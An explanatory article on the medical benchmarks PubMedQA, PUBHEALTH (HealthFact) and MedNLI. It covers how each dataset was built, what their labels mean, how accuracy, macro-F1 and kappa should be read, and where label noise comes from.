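# Medical fact-verification and entailment benchmarks for language models: what PubMedQA, PUBHEALTH (HealthFact) and MedNLI test

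## What does it mean to test whether a model can verify a medical statement?

A medical verification benchmark is a fixed collection of medical statements, each paired with a text and an answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct. A language model reads each statement and its text and gives an answer, and its score depends on how often its answers match the benchmark's. PubMedQA, PUBHEALTH and MedNLI are three examples, all dating from 2018 to 2020. The texts are abstracts of research papers in PubMedQA, fact-checks and news articles in PUBHEALTH, and sentences from clinicians' notes on hospital patients in MedNLI.

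The three benchmarks have different intended uses. Romanov and Shivade (2018) introduced MedNLI in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* and suggested that a system able to draw inferences from patient notes could check whether a patient meets the entry criteria for a clinical trial. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, saw their benchmark as a possible aid to evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing clinical decisions on high-quality studies. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, built PUBHEALTH in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, out of concern that health misinformation can cost lives. It is an open question how far one ability serves all three uses.

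### One judgement in three forms

A claim is a declarative statement whose truth or support is in question. Evidence is the text used to judge the claim. Reference evidence is evidence that the dataset supplies, rather than text that a system has to find. The label is the answer that the dataset counts as correct.

An invented claim, "Ginger tea shortens migraine attacks", could be tested against an invented trial in which 200 people drank either ginger tea or plain hot water when a migraine began, and the attacks lasted equally long in both groups. In PubMedQA's format, the model would be given the question "Does ginger tea shorten migraine attacks?" and the trial's abstract, and the label would be "no". The other possible answers are "yes" and "maybe". In PUBHEALTH, which uses a fact-checking format, the claim would stay as a statement, paired with an article about the trial and labelled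 "false". The other labels there are "true", "mixture" and "unproven".

MedNLI uses the natural language inference (NLI) format. The model receives a text it must take as given (the premise) and a statement to judge against it (the hypothesis). It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". Here the trial's result would be the premise, the claim about ginger tea would be the hypothesis, and the label would be "contradiction". MedNLI's own premises concern individual patients, so a more realistic item would pair the premise "Pt tried ginger tea for migraine, no relief" with the hypothesis "The patient's headache went away after ginger tea".

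When the trial has 200 people and a clear result, anyone who can answer in one format can answer in all of them. With only 12 people, the answers begin to differ. "No" is still a fair report of what the trial found, but a careful fact-checker might prefer "unproven", and a strict reader doing NLI might choose "neutral", because such a small study hardly rules the claim out. "Verify" can mean judging whether a claim is true or judging whether a given text supports it, and a claim can pass one test while failing the other. Jin and colleagues explicitly use the second meaning. Their annotators answered "yes" if the paper's own experiments and results supported that answer, so it holds for that paper but may not hold in general. Judging the quality of the study is a further step. *Retrieval augmented scientific claim verification* objects that only some claim-checking datasets include the information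 about study design needed to appraise the strength of the evidence.

Researchers still convert datasets from one format to another. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) treats PubMedQA as a fact-checking dataset because of its yes/no/maybe labels, and leaves out claims that lack enough information to decide, which in PubMedQA are the "maybe" items. This removes about a ninth of the labelled questions, and they are probably harder than the rest.

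### Where the formats come from

These datasets draw on two lines of research. The older is textual entailment, which developed in the 2000s through a series of shared tasks called "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE) and is now usually known as natural language inference (NLI). Its best-known dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015. Annotators saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was clearly true of it (entailment), one that was clearly false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). For MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade had doctors repeat the procedure with sentences from patient notes. The other line is claim verification, in which a system starts with a claim and often has to find the evidence itself. A standard dataset is FEVER (2018), in which systems check short claims, rewritten from Wikipedia sentences,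 against Wikipedia articles. Most fact-checking datasets of that period dealt with politics or general knowledge. For PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni wanted claims that take expertise to check. Their claims are harder to read than FEVER's, averaging 59.1 against 71.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid reading-ease scale, where a lower number means harder text.

PubMedQA grew out of question answering and doesn't fully belong to either fact verification or entailment. However, Jin and colleagues point out that answering a yes/no question from a passage closely resembles NLI, and they took one of their comparison models from NLI research. Kotonya and Toni also used entailment models, trained on SNLI, to check whether the explanations in PUBHEALTH were consistent with the claims.

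### Four names, three datasets

HealthFact and PUBHEALTH are the same dataset, though lists of medical benchmarks sometimes include them separately. The script that loads PUBHEALTH from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts datasets and models, is named "health_fact" and defines a class called HealthFact. Its description begins with the word PUBHEALTH, and its citation is to Kotonya and Toni. The site lists the data as *health_fact* under Imperial College London, where both of them worked, and has a second entry titled *Dataset Card for PUBHEALTH*. Testing a model on both entries therefore tests it on the same dataset twice.

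The names vary even within a single paper. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large suite of medical tests, uses "HealthFact Verification" as the task name in its discussion of results, PUBLICHEALTH in the matching results column, and PUBHEALTH in its appendix.

No other dataset appears to use exactly the name HealthFact, but several come close:

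- Medical researchers know a "HealthFacts" database, with an s, as in *Outcomes of thromboprophylaxis with enoxaparin vs. unfractionated heparin in medical inpatients*. It holds American hospital records from the company Cerner and has nothing to do with fact-checking. According to *HealtheDataLab*, it became Cerner Real World Data in 2020.
- HealthFC is a separate set of 750 everyday health claims, which medical experts checked against clinical trials and systematic reviews.
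- PubHealthBench, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes, consists of 8,850 multiple-choice questions about the UK government's public-health guidance.

The table gives the basic facts about the three datasets.

| | PubMedQA | PUBHEALTH (HealthFact) | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2018 |
| Source text | Abstracts of research papers in PubMed, without their conclusions | Articles from fact-checking, news and health-news-review websites | "Past Medical History" sections of hospital notes in the MIMIC-III database |
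| Size | 1,000 expert-labelled questions, plus 61,200 unlabelled and 211,300 machine-generated | 11,832 claims | 14,049 premise-hypothesis pairs |
| Who set the labels | Two medical-degree candidates | Fact-checkers and news reviewers, whose verdicts the makers merged into four labels; the makers counted news headlines as true | Four clinicians |
| Labels | yes, no, maybe | true, false, mixture, unproven | entailment, contradiction, neutral |
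| Access | Public | Public, MIT licence | Open to anyone certified to use MIMIC-III |

The size of PUBHEALTH depends on the copy. The first dataset card on Hugging Face lists 12,288 rows, 456 more than the paper. The loading script writes −1 wherever a label is missing, so anyone computing a score on that copy must first decide how to handle the unlabelled rows. MedNLI's premises come from real patients' records, so access is subject to a rule that Romanov and Shivade set out in 2018, even though names and dates have been removed.

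Readers also can't tell from a dataset's name alone what task a model performed, and the task can change which model scores higher. Besides the ordinary PubMedQA test, Wu and colleagues ran a "PubMedQA Answer Verification" task, in which the model sees a passage, a question and an answer, and judges whether the answer does answer the question. GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on the ordinary test (75.2% to 73.0%) but lower on answer verification (66.2% to 94.8%).

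### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. Older classifier models give each label a probability, so their answers are easy to collect. A chat model writes free text and may not give one of the permitted answers. Wu and colleagues included three worked examples before every question on answer verification and on their PUBHEALTH and MedNLI tasks, because even the strongest models they tried had trouble with the required format without them. They gave no examples on the ordinary PubMedQA test, which they ran as multiple choice. A chat model's score therefore partly reflects how well it follows instructions.

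A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. In PubMedQA, 55.2% of the expert-labelled questions have the label "yes", so the baseline is 55.2%. In PUBHEALTH, 6,176 of the 11,832 claims are "true", so the baseline is about 52%. MedNLI has one hypothesis of each of its three kinds for every premise, so its baseline is 33.3%. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be a poor result on PubMedQA, where it is only 4.8 points above the baseline, but a respectable start on MedNLI, where it is 26.7 points above.

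Macro-F1 is a stricter measure, designed so that a model cannot do well by neglecting the rare labels. It rests on two quantities, worked out for each label separately. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct. Recall is the share of the items carrying that label that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all the labels, however common or rare each label is.

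The program that always answers "yes" on PubMedQA shows the effect. It finds every "yes" item, so its recall for "yes" is 1, and its precision is 0.552. The F1 for "yes" is therefore 2 × 0.552 × 1 / 1.552, or 0.711. The program never answers "no" or "maybe", so its recall for both is 0 and, by convention, so is their F1. The average of the three F1 scores is 0.237. The program's accuracy is thus 55.2% but its macro-F1 is only 23.7%, the figure Jin and colleagues report for this baseline. By the same arithmetic, always answering "true" on PUBHEALTH would score about 17%, as would repeating a single answer on MedNLI.

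Accuracy and macro-F1 can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has learned anything. When Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word statistics from only 450 labelled questions, its accuracy was 53.9%, slightly worse than always answering "yes". But its macro-F1 was 36.1%, well above the baseline, so it had begun to tell the labels apart. A small neural network with the same training had a higher accuracy, 55.2%, but a macro-F1 of only 24.0%. Both of its scores are almost exactly what a program gets by answering "yes" every time.

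Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a few items can change it substantially. About 11% of PubMedQA's labelled questions are "maybe", or some 55 of the 500 in the test set, yet they determine a third of the macro-F1. The imbalance is worse in PUBHEALTH. By the row counts in Kotonya and Toni's paper, only 348 claims are "unproven", which would leave roughly 35 in a test set of 1,183 to determine a quarter of the score.

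Both measures treat the labels as correct. Cohen's kappa is a check on the labels themselves: it measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators after correcting for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a pilot for MedNLI, two doctors reached a kappa of 0.78. If both used the three labels about equally often, chance agreement would be a third, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean that they gave the same answer on about 85% of pairs. The correction matters most when one label dominates. Two annotators who each say "yes" nine times in ten would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement would give them a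 kappa of only 0.17. When two doctors disagree on a label, a model that misses it has not clearly made a mistake, which also limits what the model's score can mean.

We also need to check whether a model used the evidence. A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without the premise or the question without the abstract. If the test works as intended, this model should do little better than the majority baseline or a random guess. On MedNLI, where random guessing would give an F1 of about 33%, Romanov and Shivade found that a simple text classifier that never saw the patient's notes reached 61.9%. A model that scores 65% there is well above chance but only about three points above that classifier, so its score is weak evidence that it can read a patient's notes.

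## How was PubMedQA built, and what does its yes, no or maybe stand for?

Jin and colleagues built PubMedQA by collecting papers that have a question as their title and an abstract divided under headings such as "Methods", "Results" and "Conclusions". In such a paper, the conclusions answer the title's question and the rest of the abstract gives the evidence. The papers came from PubMed, a search engine that covered more than 25 million biomedical references at the time. About 760,000 articles had a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those also had an abstract with headings.

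Jin and colleagues split each abstract in two. The conclusion became the "long answer", and everything before it became the context, which averages about 239 words and is normally the only evidence a model gets. They reduced each answer to yes, no or maybe instead of asking models to write the conclusion, which they expected to be extremely hard because researchers phrase conclusions in so many ways.

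The PubMedQA paper uses a heart-surgery study as its example. *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* (Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou, 2011) is a retrospective study of 203 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Before the operation, 77 of them were taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and 126 were not. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, followed the operation in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others (p = 0.005). In PubMedQA, the title is the question, and the abstract's objective, methods and results form the context. The long answer is the abstract's last sentence, which reports that statin therapy before surgery "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation, and the label is "yes".

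In many reading tests, paid workers invent questions about a passage, which can make the questions artificial. In PubMedQA, the same researchers wrote both the question and the evidence, so the evidence always bears on the question. But they worded the title already knowing the result, unlike a doctor with a question about a patient. The 120,000 articles are only about half a percent of PubMed, and they overrepresent clinical research topics such as risk assessment, survival analysis and pregnancy outcomes. Nearly all the items concern studies of people, so the benchmark covers little laboratory biology.

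### The three subsets

Only a small part of PubMedQA has labels that people assigned. The rest is training material.

| Subset | Items | Where the question comes from | Where the answer comes from | Yes / no / maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | The article's title | Two annotators | 55.2% / 33.8% / 11.0% |
| Unlabelled | 61,249 | The article's title | None supplied | Unknown |
| Artificial | 211,269 | A statement title, which a program turned into a question | Whether the title contains a negation | 92.8% / 7.2% / 0% |

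Many question titles have no yes-or-no answer. Jin and colleagues checked 2,173 titles by hand and rejected 1,091, including "What Is Missing for a Better Therapeutic Approach?" For the unlabelled subset, they automated this step with a simple rule that removed questions starting with words like "what" or "which" and questions that required a choice between several things. The rule gave the same result as one annotator on over 93% of titles, so up to 7% of the unlabelled questions may not fit the format, or the rule may have removed some that did.

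The artificial subset comes from articles whose titles state a finding. One title reads "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome". A program put "Do" in front, added a question mark and recorded the answer "yes". Another title reported that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain kind of injury. The program removed the negation, asked whether such grafts do have more injury, and recorded "no". (For the patients this "no" is good news. The labels depend only on how the question is worded.)

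Nobody read the abstracts to produce these answers. The method cannot produce a "maybe" and produces very few "no" answers, presumably because researchers seldom write titles saying that something did not happen. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and the noise, and use this subset only for early training.

They randomly divided the labelled subset into 500 questions for development and 500 for testing. According to the documentation of Inspect Evals, a library of model tests from the UK AI Security Institute, the dataset's original release on Hugging Face wrongly presents all 1,000 questions as the test set. Inspect Evals uses only the 500 official test questions. AIMS's *MedHELM PubMedQA*, a Stanford page of results for 13 models, covers all 1,000. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, and a model trained on the development questions will have seen half the answers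 in the longer version.

### Two annotators with different information

The two M.D. candidates who labelled the 1,000 questions did not do the same job:

1. They drew an article at random and discarded it if its title had no yes, no or maybe answer.
2. The first annotator read the question, the context and the conclusion, and chose a label.
3. The second annotator read the question and the context, without the conclusion, and chose a label.
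4. If the two labels matched, that label became the official one.
5. If they differed, the annotators discussed the item. They recorded whatever label they agreed on, and dropped the item if they could not agree.

Jin and colleagues call the first annotator's task the reasoning-free setting because that annotator sees the conclusion, which usually reveals the answer. The second annotator works without the conclusion, in what they call the reasoning-required setting, and so do models in the main test.

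The fifth step probably made the benchmark a little easier, because it removed questions on which two medically trained readers could not agree even after a discussion, and these are likely to be the most ambiguous ones. Jin and colleagues do not say how many they dropped. If they screened only the 2,173 titles, 1,082 passed the first check and 1,000 reached the final set, so this step removed at most 82.

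### What the three answers mean

Jin and colleagues tied each answer in PubMedQA to the paper's results. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because almost any medical question could be answered "maybe", since a treatment that helps most patients will fail some. For a question such as "Do patients benefit from drug X?", the label is "yes" if the treated and control groups differed significantly in an outcome, and "no" if they did not.

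The statin item shows that this rule doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. Sakamoto and colleagues did not assign patients to statins at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect the heart. They tried to adjust for this with a statistical model, and estimated that statins cut the odds of atrial fibrillation by about two-thirds. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.107 to 0.998, just below the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The researchers wrote "seems to reduce", but the label is a plain "yes", as it would be for a randomised trial of 10,000 people. A model that answered "maybe" because the study was small and observational would be marked wrong, even though its answer would be a reasonable reading of the evidence.

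"No" has a similar problem, since it also covers studies that were too small to find an effect. In the statin study, 12 of 77 patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation, against 42 of 126 others. If the hospital had treated a quarter as many people and seen nearly the same rates, 3 of 19 against 11 of 32, a standard chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.15. That is not significant, so the rule would change the label from "yes" to "no", even though statins appeared just as effective. A reader who took "no" to mean "statins don't prevent atrial fibrillation" would be misled.

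The rule about significance also works only when a study compares two groups, and many don't. Jin and colleagues examined 200 of the labelled questions and found that 57.5% required comparing groups. Another 16% required interpreting figures from a single group. One PubMedQA question is "Syncope during bathing in infants, a pediatric form of water-induced urticaria?" (Syncope is fainting, and urticaria is hives.) The context describes eight infants who went pale and limp in the bath, a family history of skin reactions to water or sun, and a rise in blood histamine in the two infants who were tested. There is no control group and no significance test. An annotator must judge whether the evidence for the diagnosis is strong enough, and the written criteria give little guidance on how strong it must be.

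In the sample, 26% of questions asked whether a therapy was good or necessary, such as "Should circumcision be performed in childhood?" An abstract can report complication rates, but whether they justify the operation depends partly on values. For these questions, the label records the answer that the paper's results seem to support.

PubMedQA's annotators used "maybe" in only two situations. In one, the paper describes some conditions in which the answer is yes and others in which it is no. In the other, the question asks about several things at once and the answer is yes for only some of them, as when a drug helps with disease A but not with disease B. In strict logic, the answer to "Does the drug help with A and B?" would be no, but the annotators deliberately labeled such questions "maybe".

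So "maybe" mostly means that the results were mixed, not that the evidence was weak, even though Jin and colleagues say they added it to cover uncertain cases. A cautious person would naturally say "maybe" about a small study with an unclear result, but under these criteria the right answer would usually be "no". A model given only the three words, without definitions, has to infer what the annotators meant by them. Some of its errors on "maybe" items may therefore come from the missing definition rather than from misreading the study.

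### Is only 1% of the labels wrong?

The annotators could both make the same mistake, in which case a wrong label would enter the dataset without any discussion. Jin and colleagues estimate that the resulting error rate "could be as low as 1%". They get this figure from the annotators' scores against the final labels. The first annotator, who saw the conclusions, matched 90.4% of the labels in the test set and so missed 9.6%. The second matched 78.0% and missed 22.0%. The estimate is half the product of the two error rates:

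½ × 0.096 × 0.22 ≈ 0.011

They do not explain the half, but it is probably there because every question has two wrong answers. Two people who both answer incorrectly would pick the same one about half the time.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent, which is hard to believe. Both had similar training and read the same abstract, so an abstract that confused one is likely to have confused the other. If all their mistakes fell on the hardest 30% of questions and were independent within that group, the same calculation would give about 3.5%, more than three times the published figure.

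The two error rates also cannot include the mistakes being estimated, which are those both annotators made. When the annotators agreed, their answer became the label and both counted as right, even if they had misread the paper in the same way. The 9.6% and 22.0% therefore come entirely from questions on which they disagreed, and their true error rates must be higher if they shared any mistakes.

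The estimate also leaves out mistakes made in the discussions. We can work out roughly how many discussions there were from the annotators' scores. In the test set of 500 questions, the first annotator missed 48 labels and the second missed 110. Each disagreement means that one or both of them were wrong, so they must have disagreed on between 110 and 158 questions, or 22% to 32% of the test set. If a tenth of these discussions ended in the wrong answer, they would add 11 to 16 wrong labels, or 2% to 3% of the test set.

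None of this proves that the error rate is high. Jin and colleagues suggested that it might be 1% at best, but some later researchers assume a far higher figure. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) reported that Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 achieved a best score of 81.8% on the test set. They thought the remaining failures of this and other strong models were largely due to label noise, "especially given human performance is 78.0%".

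An accuracy of 81.8% leaves 91 wrong answers. If 1% of the labels were wrong, those five labels could explain very few of the 91. For Singhal and colleagues to be right, dozens of labels would have to be wrong or at least open to dispute. That is possible, since the annotators first disagreed on more than a hundred. However, the 78.0% is poor evidence for it, because that figure comes from a person who had not seen the conclusions, and many of the misses may be questions that are hard to answer without them. The first annotator's 9.6% is a better guide to how often a reader with all the information would dispute a label, and it would still account for only about half of Med-PaLM 2's errors.

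All these estimates concern whether a label matches its paper's conclusion, not whether that conclusion is right. The "yes" on the statin question would still be correct if larger trials found that statins have no effect on atrial fibrillation.

### What the human score measures

The 78.0% is the score of one person, the second annotator. The PubMedQA website lists it in its ranking as "Human Performance", and it has become the standard point of comparison for models.

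The second annotator also helped to write the answer key. When the two annotators agreed, their answer became the label, so the second annotator was automatically marked correct. When they disagreed, they settled the label by discussion. A doctor who answered the same questions from the same abstracts, but had no part in the labelling, would probably have matched fewer of the labels. The first annotator's 90.4% has the same flaw.

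Jin and colleagues call the scores lower bounds on human performance, because earlier work on another dataset found that a group of annotators does significantly better than one. Groups may well do better, and specialists who knew the statistics well might also do better than an M.D. candidate. But the second annotator's advantage pushes the scores up, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. With only 500 questions, chance adds a further margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points either way.

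The scores also allow a rough calculation of Cohen's kappa. If each annotator used the three labels about as often as they occur in the final dataset, they would have agreed 43% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 68% to 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.44 to 0.61. This is well below the 0.78 that two doctors reached in the pilot for MedNLI. The comparison slightly disadvantages PubMedQA, since only one of its annotators had the conclusions. Still, two trained readers of the same study often gave different answers, and a model that reads only the context lacks the conclusions, as the second annotator did.

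A model that scores above 78.0% has therefore matched the official labels more often than one M.D. candidate did. That is a respectable result, but weak evidence that the model reads research better than doctors do.

### Does the task need quantitative reasoning?

Jin and colleagues describe PubMedQA as the first question-answering dataset that requires reasoning over biomedical research texts, "especially their quantitative contents". To support this, they report that 96.5% of the 200 questions they sampled require reasoning about quantities.

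In 75.5% of the contexts in the same sample, the abstract also states in words what the numbers mean, which weakens the claim considerably. The statin abstract, for example, gives the rates of 16% and 33% and the p-value, but the same sentence says that atrial fibrillation was "significantly lower in the Statin group". A reader could answer the question without the numbers, just by recognizing that the wording "lower in the Statin group" matches "statins reduce" in the question.

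Only 21.0% of the contexts give numbers without any such description, and the remaining 3.5% have no numbers. In one example with numbers alone, 30-day mortality was 12.4% in patients under 70 and 22% in those over 70, with p < 0.001. This takes elementary quantitative reasoning, because the reader must see that 22 is larger than 12.4 and know that such a small p-value counts as significant.

If the sample is typical, about 105 of the 500 test questions (21%) clearly depend on reading numbers. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because an abstract may describe one result in words but give the result that matters for the question only as a number. It is very unlikely to be close to 96.5%, though. A model could get all 105 wrong and still score 79%, slightly above the human score, so accuracy on the whole test is a poor measure of whether a model can interpret statistics. Separate scores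 for questions that do and don't depend on numbers would help, as would a test of how far scores fall when the numbers are deleted from the contexts, but the original results include neither.

### The first models

The strongest model in the 2019 paper was BioBERT, a version of the language model BERT further trained on PubMed abstracts and full biomedical articles. That training text very likely included some of the test questions' own abstracts, with their conclusions. The labelled subset provided only 450 training examples at a time, plus 50 for checking progress. With only those labelled examples, BioBERT did scarcely better than a program that always answers "yes", with an accuracy of 57.0% and a macro-F1 of 28.5%.

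To get further, Jin and colleagues used the other two subsets:

1. They first trained BioBERT on the artificial questions and their contexts.
2. They trained a second copy to answer from the conclusions, which is easier, and had it label the unlabelled questions. They kept the answers it was most confident about, in the same proportions of yes, no and maybe as in the labelled subset.
3. They trained the first copy on these machine-made labels, this time with the context in place of the conclusion.
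4. They finished with the 450 labelled examples.

The full procedure raised accuracy to 67.7%. Most of the gain came from the quantity of data. Training on only the artificial questions and then the labelled ones gave 66.9%, even though the artificial questions contain no "maybe" and almost no "no" answers. Using the machine-labelled questions instead of the artificial ones gave a slightly lower accuracy, 66.1%, but a better macro-F1 (50.8% against 46.2%), perhaps because they include some "maybe" items.

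The best published result, 68.1%, came from also training BioBERT to predict which words appeared in the hidden conclusion. Jin and colleagues write that this clearly improves performance, and it raised 28 of the 40 scores they compared. The best model improved by 0.4 points, or about two questions out of 500.

The table compares BioBERT with the two annotators.

| | Human accuracy | Human macro-F1 | BioBERT accuracy | BioBERT macro-F1 |
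|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion hidden | 78.0% | 72.2% | 68.1% | 52.7% |
| Conclusion shown | 90.4% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 63.5% |

Hiding the conclusion appears to lower accuracy by about the same amount for the model and the humans, between 12 and 13 points. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two human scores belong to different people and the two BioBERT scores come from different training procedures. The model that scored 80.8% with conclusions was trained on only the artificial and labelled questions, and the equivalent model without conclusions scored 66.9%, a drop of about 14 points. Because the conclusion helps so much, anyone who reports a PubMedQA score needs to say whether the model was given it.

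Even when given the conclusion, BioBERT got about one question in five wrong, and the first annotator got nearly one in ten wrong. Readers have to label a conclusion such as "seems to reduce" as yes, no or maybe before it can be scored, and they don't always choose the same label.

With the conclusion hidden, BioBERT trailed the humans by 9.9 points on accuracy and 19.5 points on macro-F1. The macro-F1 gap was probably larger because BioBERT had particular trouble with "maybe", the rarest label. A model that never predicts "maybe" can in principle reach 89% accuracy on PubMedQA, well above the human score, but its macro-F1 will be below 66.7%.

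## How was PUBHEALTH built, and whose verdicts are its labels?

Kotonya and Toni built PUBHEALTH by collecting claims from eight websites and converting the verdicts they found there into four labels. This gave them almost 12,000 labelled claims, each with an article and a short explanation. They did not have annotators read each claim and choose a label, as two M.D. candidates did for PubMedQA's test questions. The websites did not all judge the same thing, and two of them gave no verdicts.

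### From 39,301 claims to 11,832

Kotonya and Toni began by scraping 39,301 claims. Five fact-checking websites (Snopes, PolitiFact, TruthOrFiction, FactCheck and Full Fact) supplied 27,578 of them. Another 9,023 were headlines from the health pages of the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters. The remaining 2,700 came from HealthNewsReview, an American website that graded health journalism. For each claim, they saved the full article, a passage to serve as the explanation and, where available, the text of the article's sources. The articles date from October 1995 to May 2020.

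They then cut the collection down with several rules:

1. They removed headlines that began with phrases such as "AP Interview" or "Correction", because it would be hard to call these true or false.
2. They discarded claims whose original verdict did not fit any of their four labels.
3. They kept only entries that mentioned more than three different terms from a list of about 7,000 health terms.
4. They kept only claims of 25 to 400 characters, since shorter texts were rarely complete claims and longer ones might contain several. They also dropped claims that ended in a question mark, and entries with very short explanations.

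The health filter is loose. Most of its terms come from medical websites such as the NHS's, but Kotonya and Toni added 65 by hand, including "death", "bleeding", "hospital" and "nurse". A report of a bus crash that contained those four words would pass. Kotonya and Toni also kept claims that mix health with politics, to cover a wide range of subjects. One claim concerns the rules for admitting Medicare patients to hospital under Obamacare, and another is the headline "Judge dismisses lawsuit over release of vaccination data". Checking these claims requires more knowledge of law and policy than of medicine.

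Only 19% of the claims from fact-checking websites were kept, because most of them concerned politics or the economy, compared with 45% of the news headlines and 89% of the HealthNewsReview items. The fact-checking websites' share therefore fell from 70% of the original collection to 45% of the finished dataset.

### How 141 verdicts became four labels

The websites used 141 different verdicts between them. The table shows how Kotonya and Toni sorted some of these.

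| PUBHEALTH label | Some of the original verdicts |
|---|---|
| true | "true", "mostly-true", four or five stars, "no-flip", "authorship confirmed!" |
| mixture | "half-true", three stars, "misleading", "outdated", "cherry picks" |
| false | "false", "barely-true", "pants-fire", two stars or fewer, "disputed", "misattributed" |
| unproven | "unproven", "no evidence", "unsupported", "investigation pending!" |

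Reducing 141 verdicts to four requires some arbitrary choices, and most of these are reasonable. "Barely-true" claims are labeled "false", which is defensible, though they contain some truth and could have gone under "mixture". The more important problem is that some verdicts are not about whether a claim is correct. PolitiFact uses "no-flip" for a politician who has not changed position on an issue. "Authorship confirmed!" means that the person credited with a text really wrote it. If a doctor did write a widely shared letter full of bad advice, a fact-checker could correctly give it this verdict, and PUBHEALTH would label the claim "true".

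The sorting also contains at least one inconsistency. "Truth! but resolved!" became "mixture", while "truth! but now resolved!" became "true". Kotonya and Toni don't report how many claims had each original verdict, so the effect of such cases is unknown. It is probably small, because many of the odder verdicts look like they were written for a single story.

### More than half the labels are not fact-checkers' verdicts

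The source of a label matters more than the details of the sorting, so the next table groups Kotonya and Toni's counts by kind of website.

| Source | Claims | true | false | mixture | unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fact-checking websites | 5,326 (45%) | 1,254 | 2,731 | 993 | 348 |
| AP and Reuters | 4,103 (35%) | 4,103 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HealthNewsReview | 2,403 (20%) | 819 | 839 | 745 | 0 |
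| All | 11,832 | 6,176 | 3,570 | 1,738 | 348 |

Kotonya and Toni assumed the two news agencies' headlines were all true because both agencies are reputable. The agencies had not rated the headlines. These headlines make up 66% of the "true" class, and HealthNewsReview supplies another 13%. Only about one in five "true" labels comes from a fact-checker who investigated a claim and found it true.

The assumption is probably right for nearly all the headlines, since AP and Reuters seldom publish headlines that are plainly false. But many of them are poor tests of medical fact-checking. "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths" is true if some families told lawmakers about deaths that they blamed on heparin, a blood thinner. The label doesn't show whether heparin killed anyone, which is a separate medical question. In *HealthFC*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2023) similarly call PUBHEALTH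 relatively noisy because news titles often don't make a single factual claim.

The arrangement also ties the labels closely to the websites, so a model could guess "true" from a news agency's style without checking the claim.

### What HealthNewsReview's stars measure

HealthNewsReview gave each news story up to five stars. Kotonya and Toni treated four or five stars as "true", three as "mixture" and two or fewer as "false". The stars mostly don't rate the truth of a claim, so this conversion makes little sense.

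Gary Schwitzer, the journalist who founded the site, took its ten criteria from an Australian project. Reviewers asked whether a story:

- discussed the costs of the treatment or test
- put numbers on its benefits
- explained and put numbers on its harms
- grasped the quality of the evidence
- avoided "disease-mongering", such as presenting a normal state of health as an illness
- used independent sources and identified conflicts of interest
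- compared it with the existing alternatives
- made clear whether it was available
- established whether it was really new
- went beyond the press release

None of these criteria covers whether the story's main claim is true. The criterion about evidence comes closest, but a story can honestly describe weak evidence for a claim that later turns out to be wrong.

In *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer*, Dai, Sun and Wang (2020) explain that the overall score is proportional to the number of criteria a story meets, so a story that meets six of the ten would get three stars. Results for 1,854 stories, given by Schwitzer (2013) in *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide*, show how easily an accurate story could lose stars. Where the criterion applied, only 30% of stories dealt adequately with costs, 34% with benefits and 35% with harms. They did much better on novelty (78%),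 availability (76%), disease-mongering (78%) and not relying on a press release (92%). An invented story, "New tablet lowers blood pressure", might pass those four criteria and fail the other six. It would get two stars, and PUBHEALTH would label its headline "false" even if the tablet worked.

There is still a case for using the stars, because sloppy reporting and false claims often go together. Schwitzer found that health stories tended to exaggerate benefits and play down harms. According to WUSF's *website tracks accuracy of health claims stories* (2016), the reviewers looked at accuracy as well as completeness. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, describes a one-star story in which the *Guardian* announced that virtual reality would help detect the early risk of Alzheimer's disease. The reviewers called this misleading because the researchers had not yet recruited anyone. Labelling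 that headline "false" is harsh but not absurd.

However, a story's total number of stars is a poor guide to how it did on any one criterion. Dai and colleagues found little or no correlation between the ten criteria, so a story that ignored costs was hardly more likely than others to misjudge the evidence. They also found that all ten contributed about equally to the overall score, although Schwitzer writes that he never considered them equally important. A story could score low because it made a false claim, or just as easily because it left out information about price, availability and alternatives.

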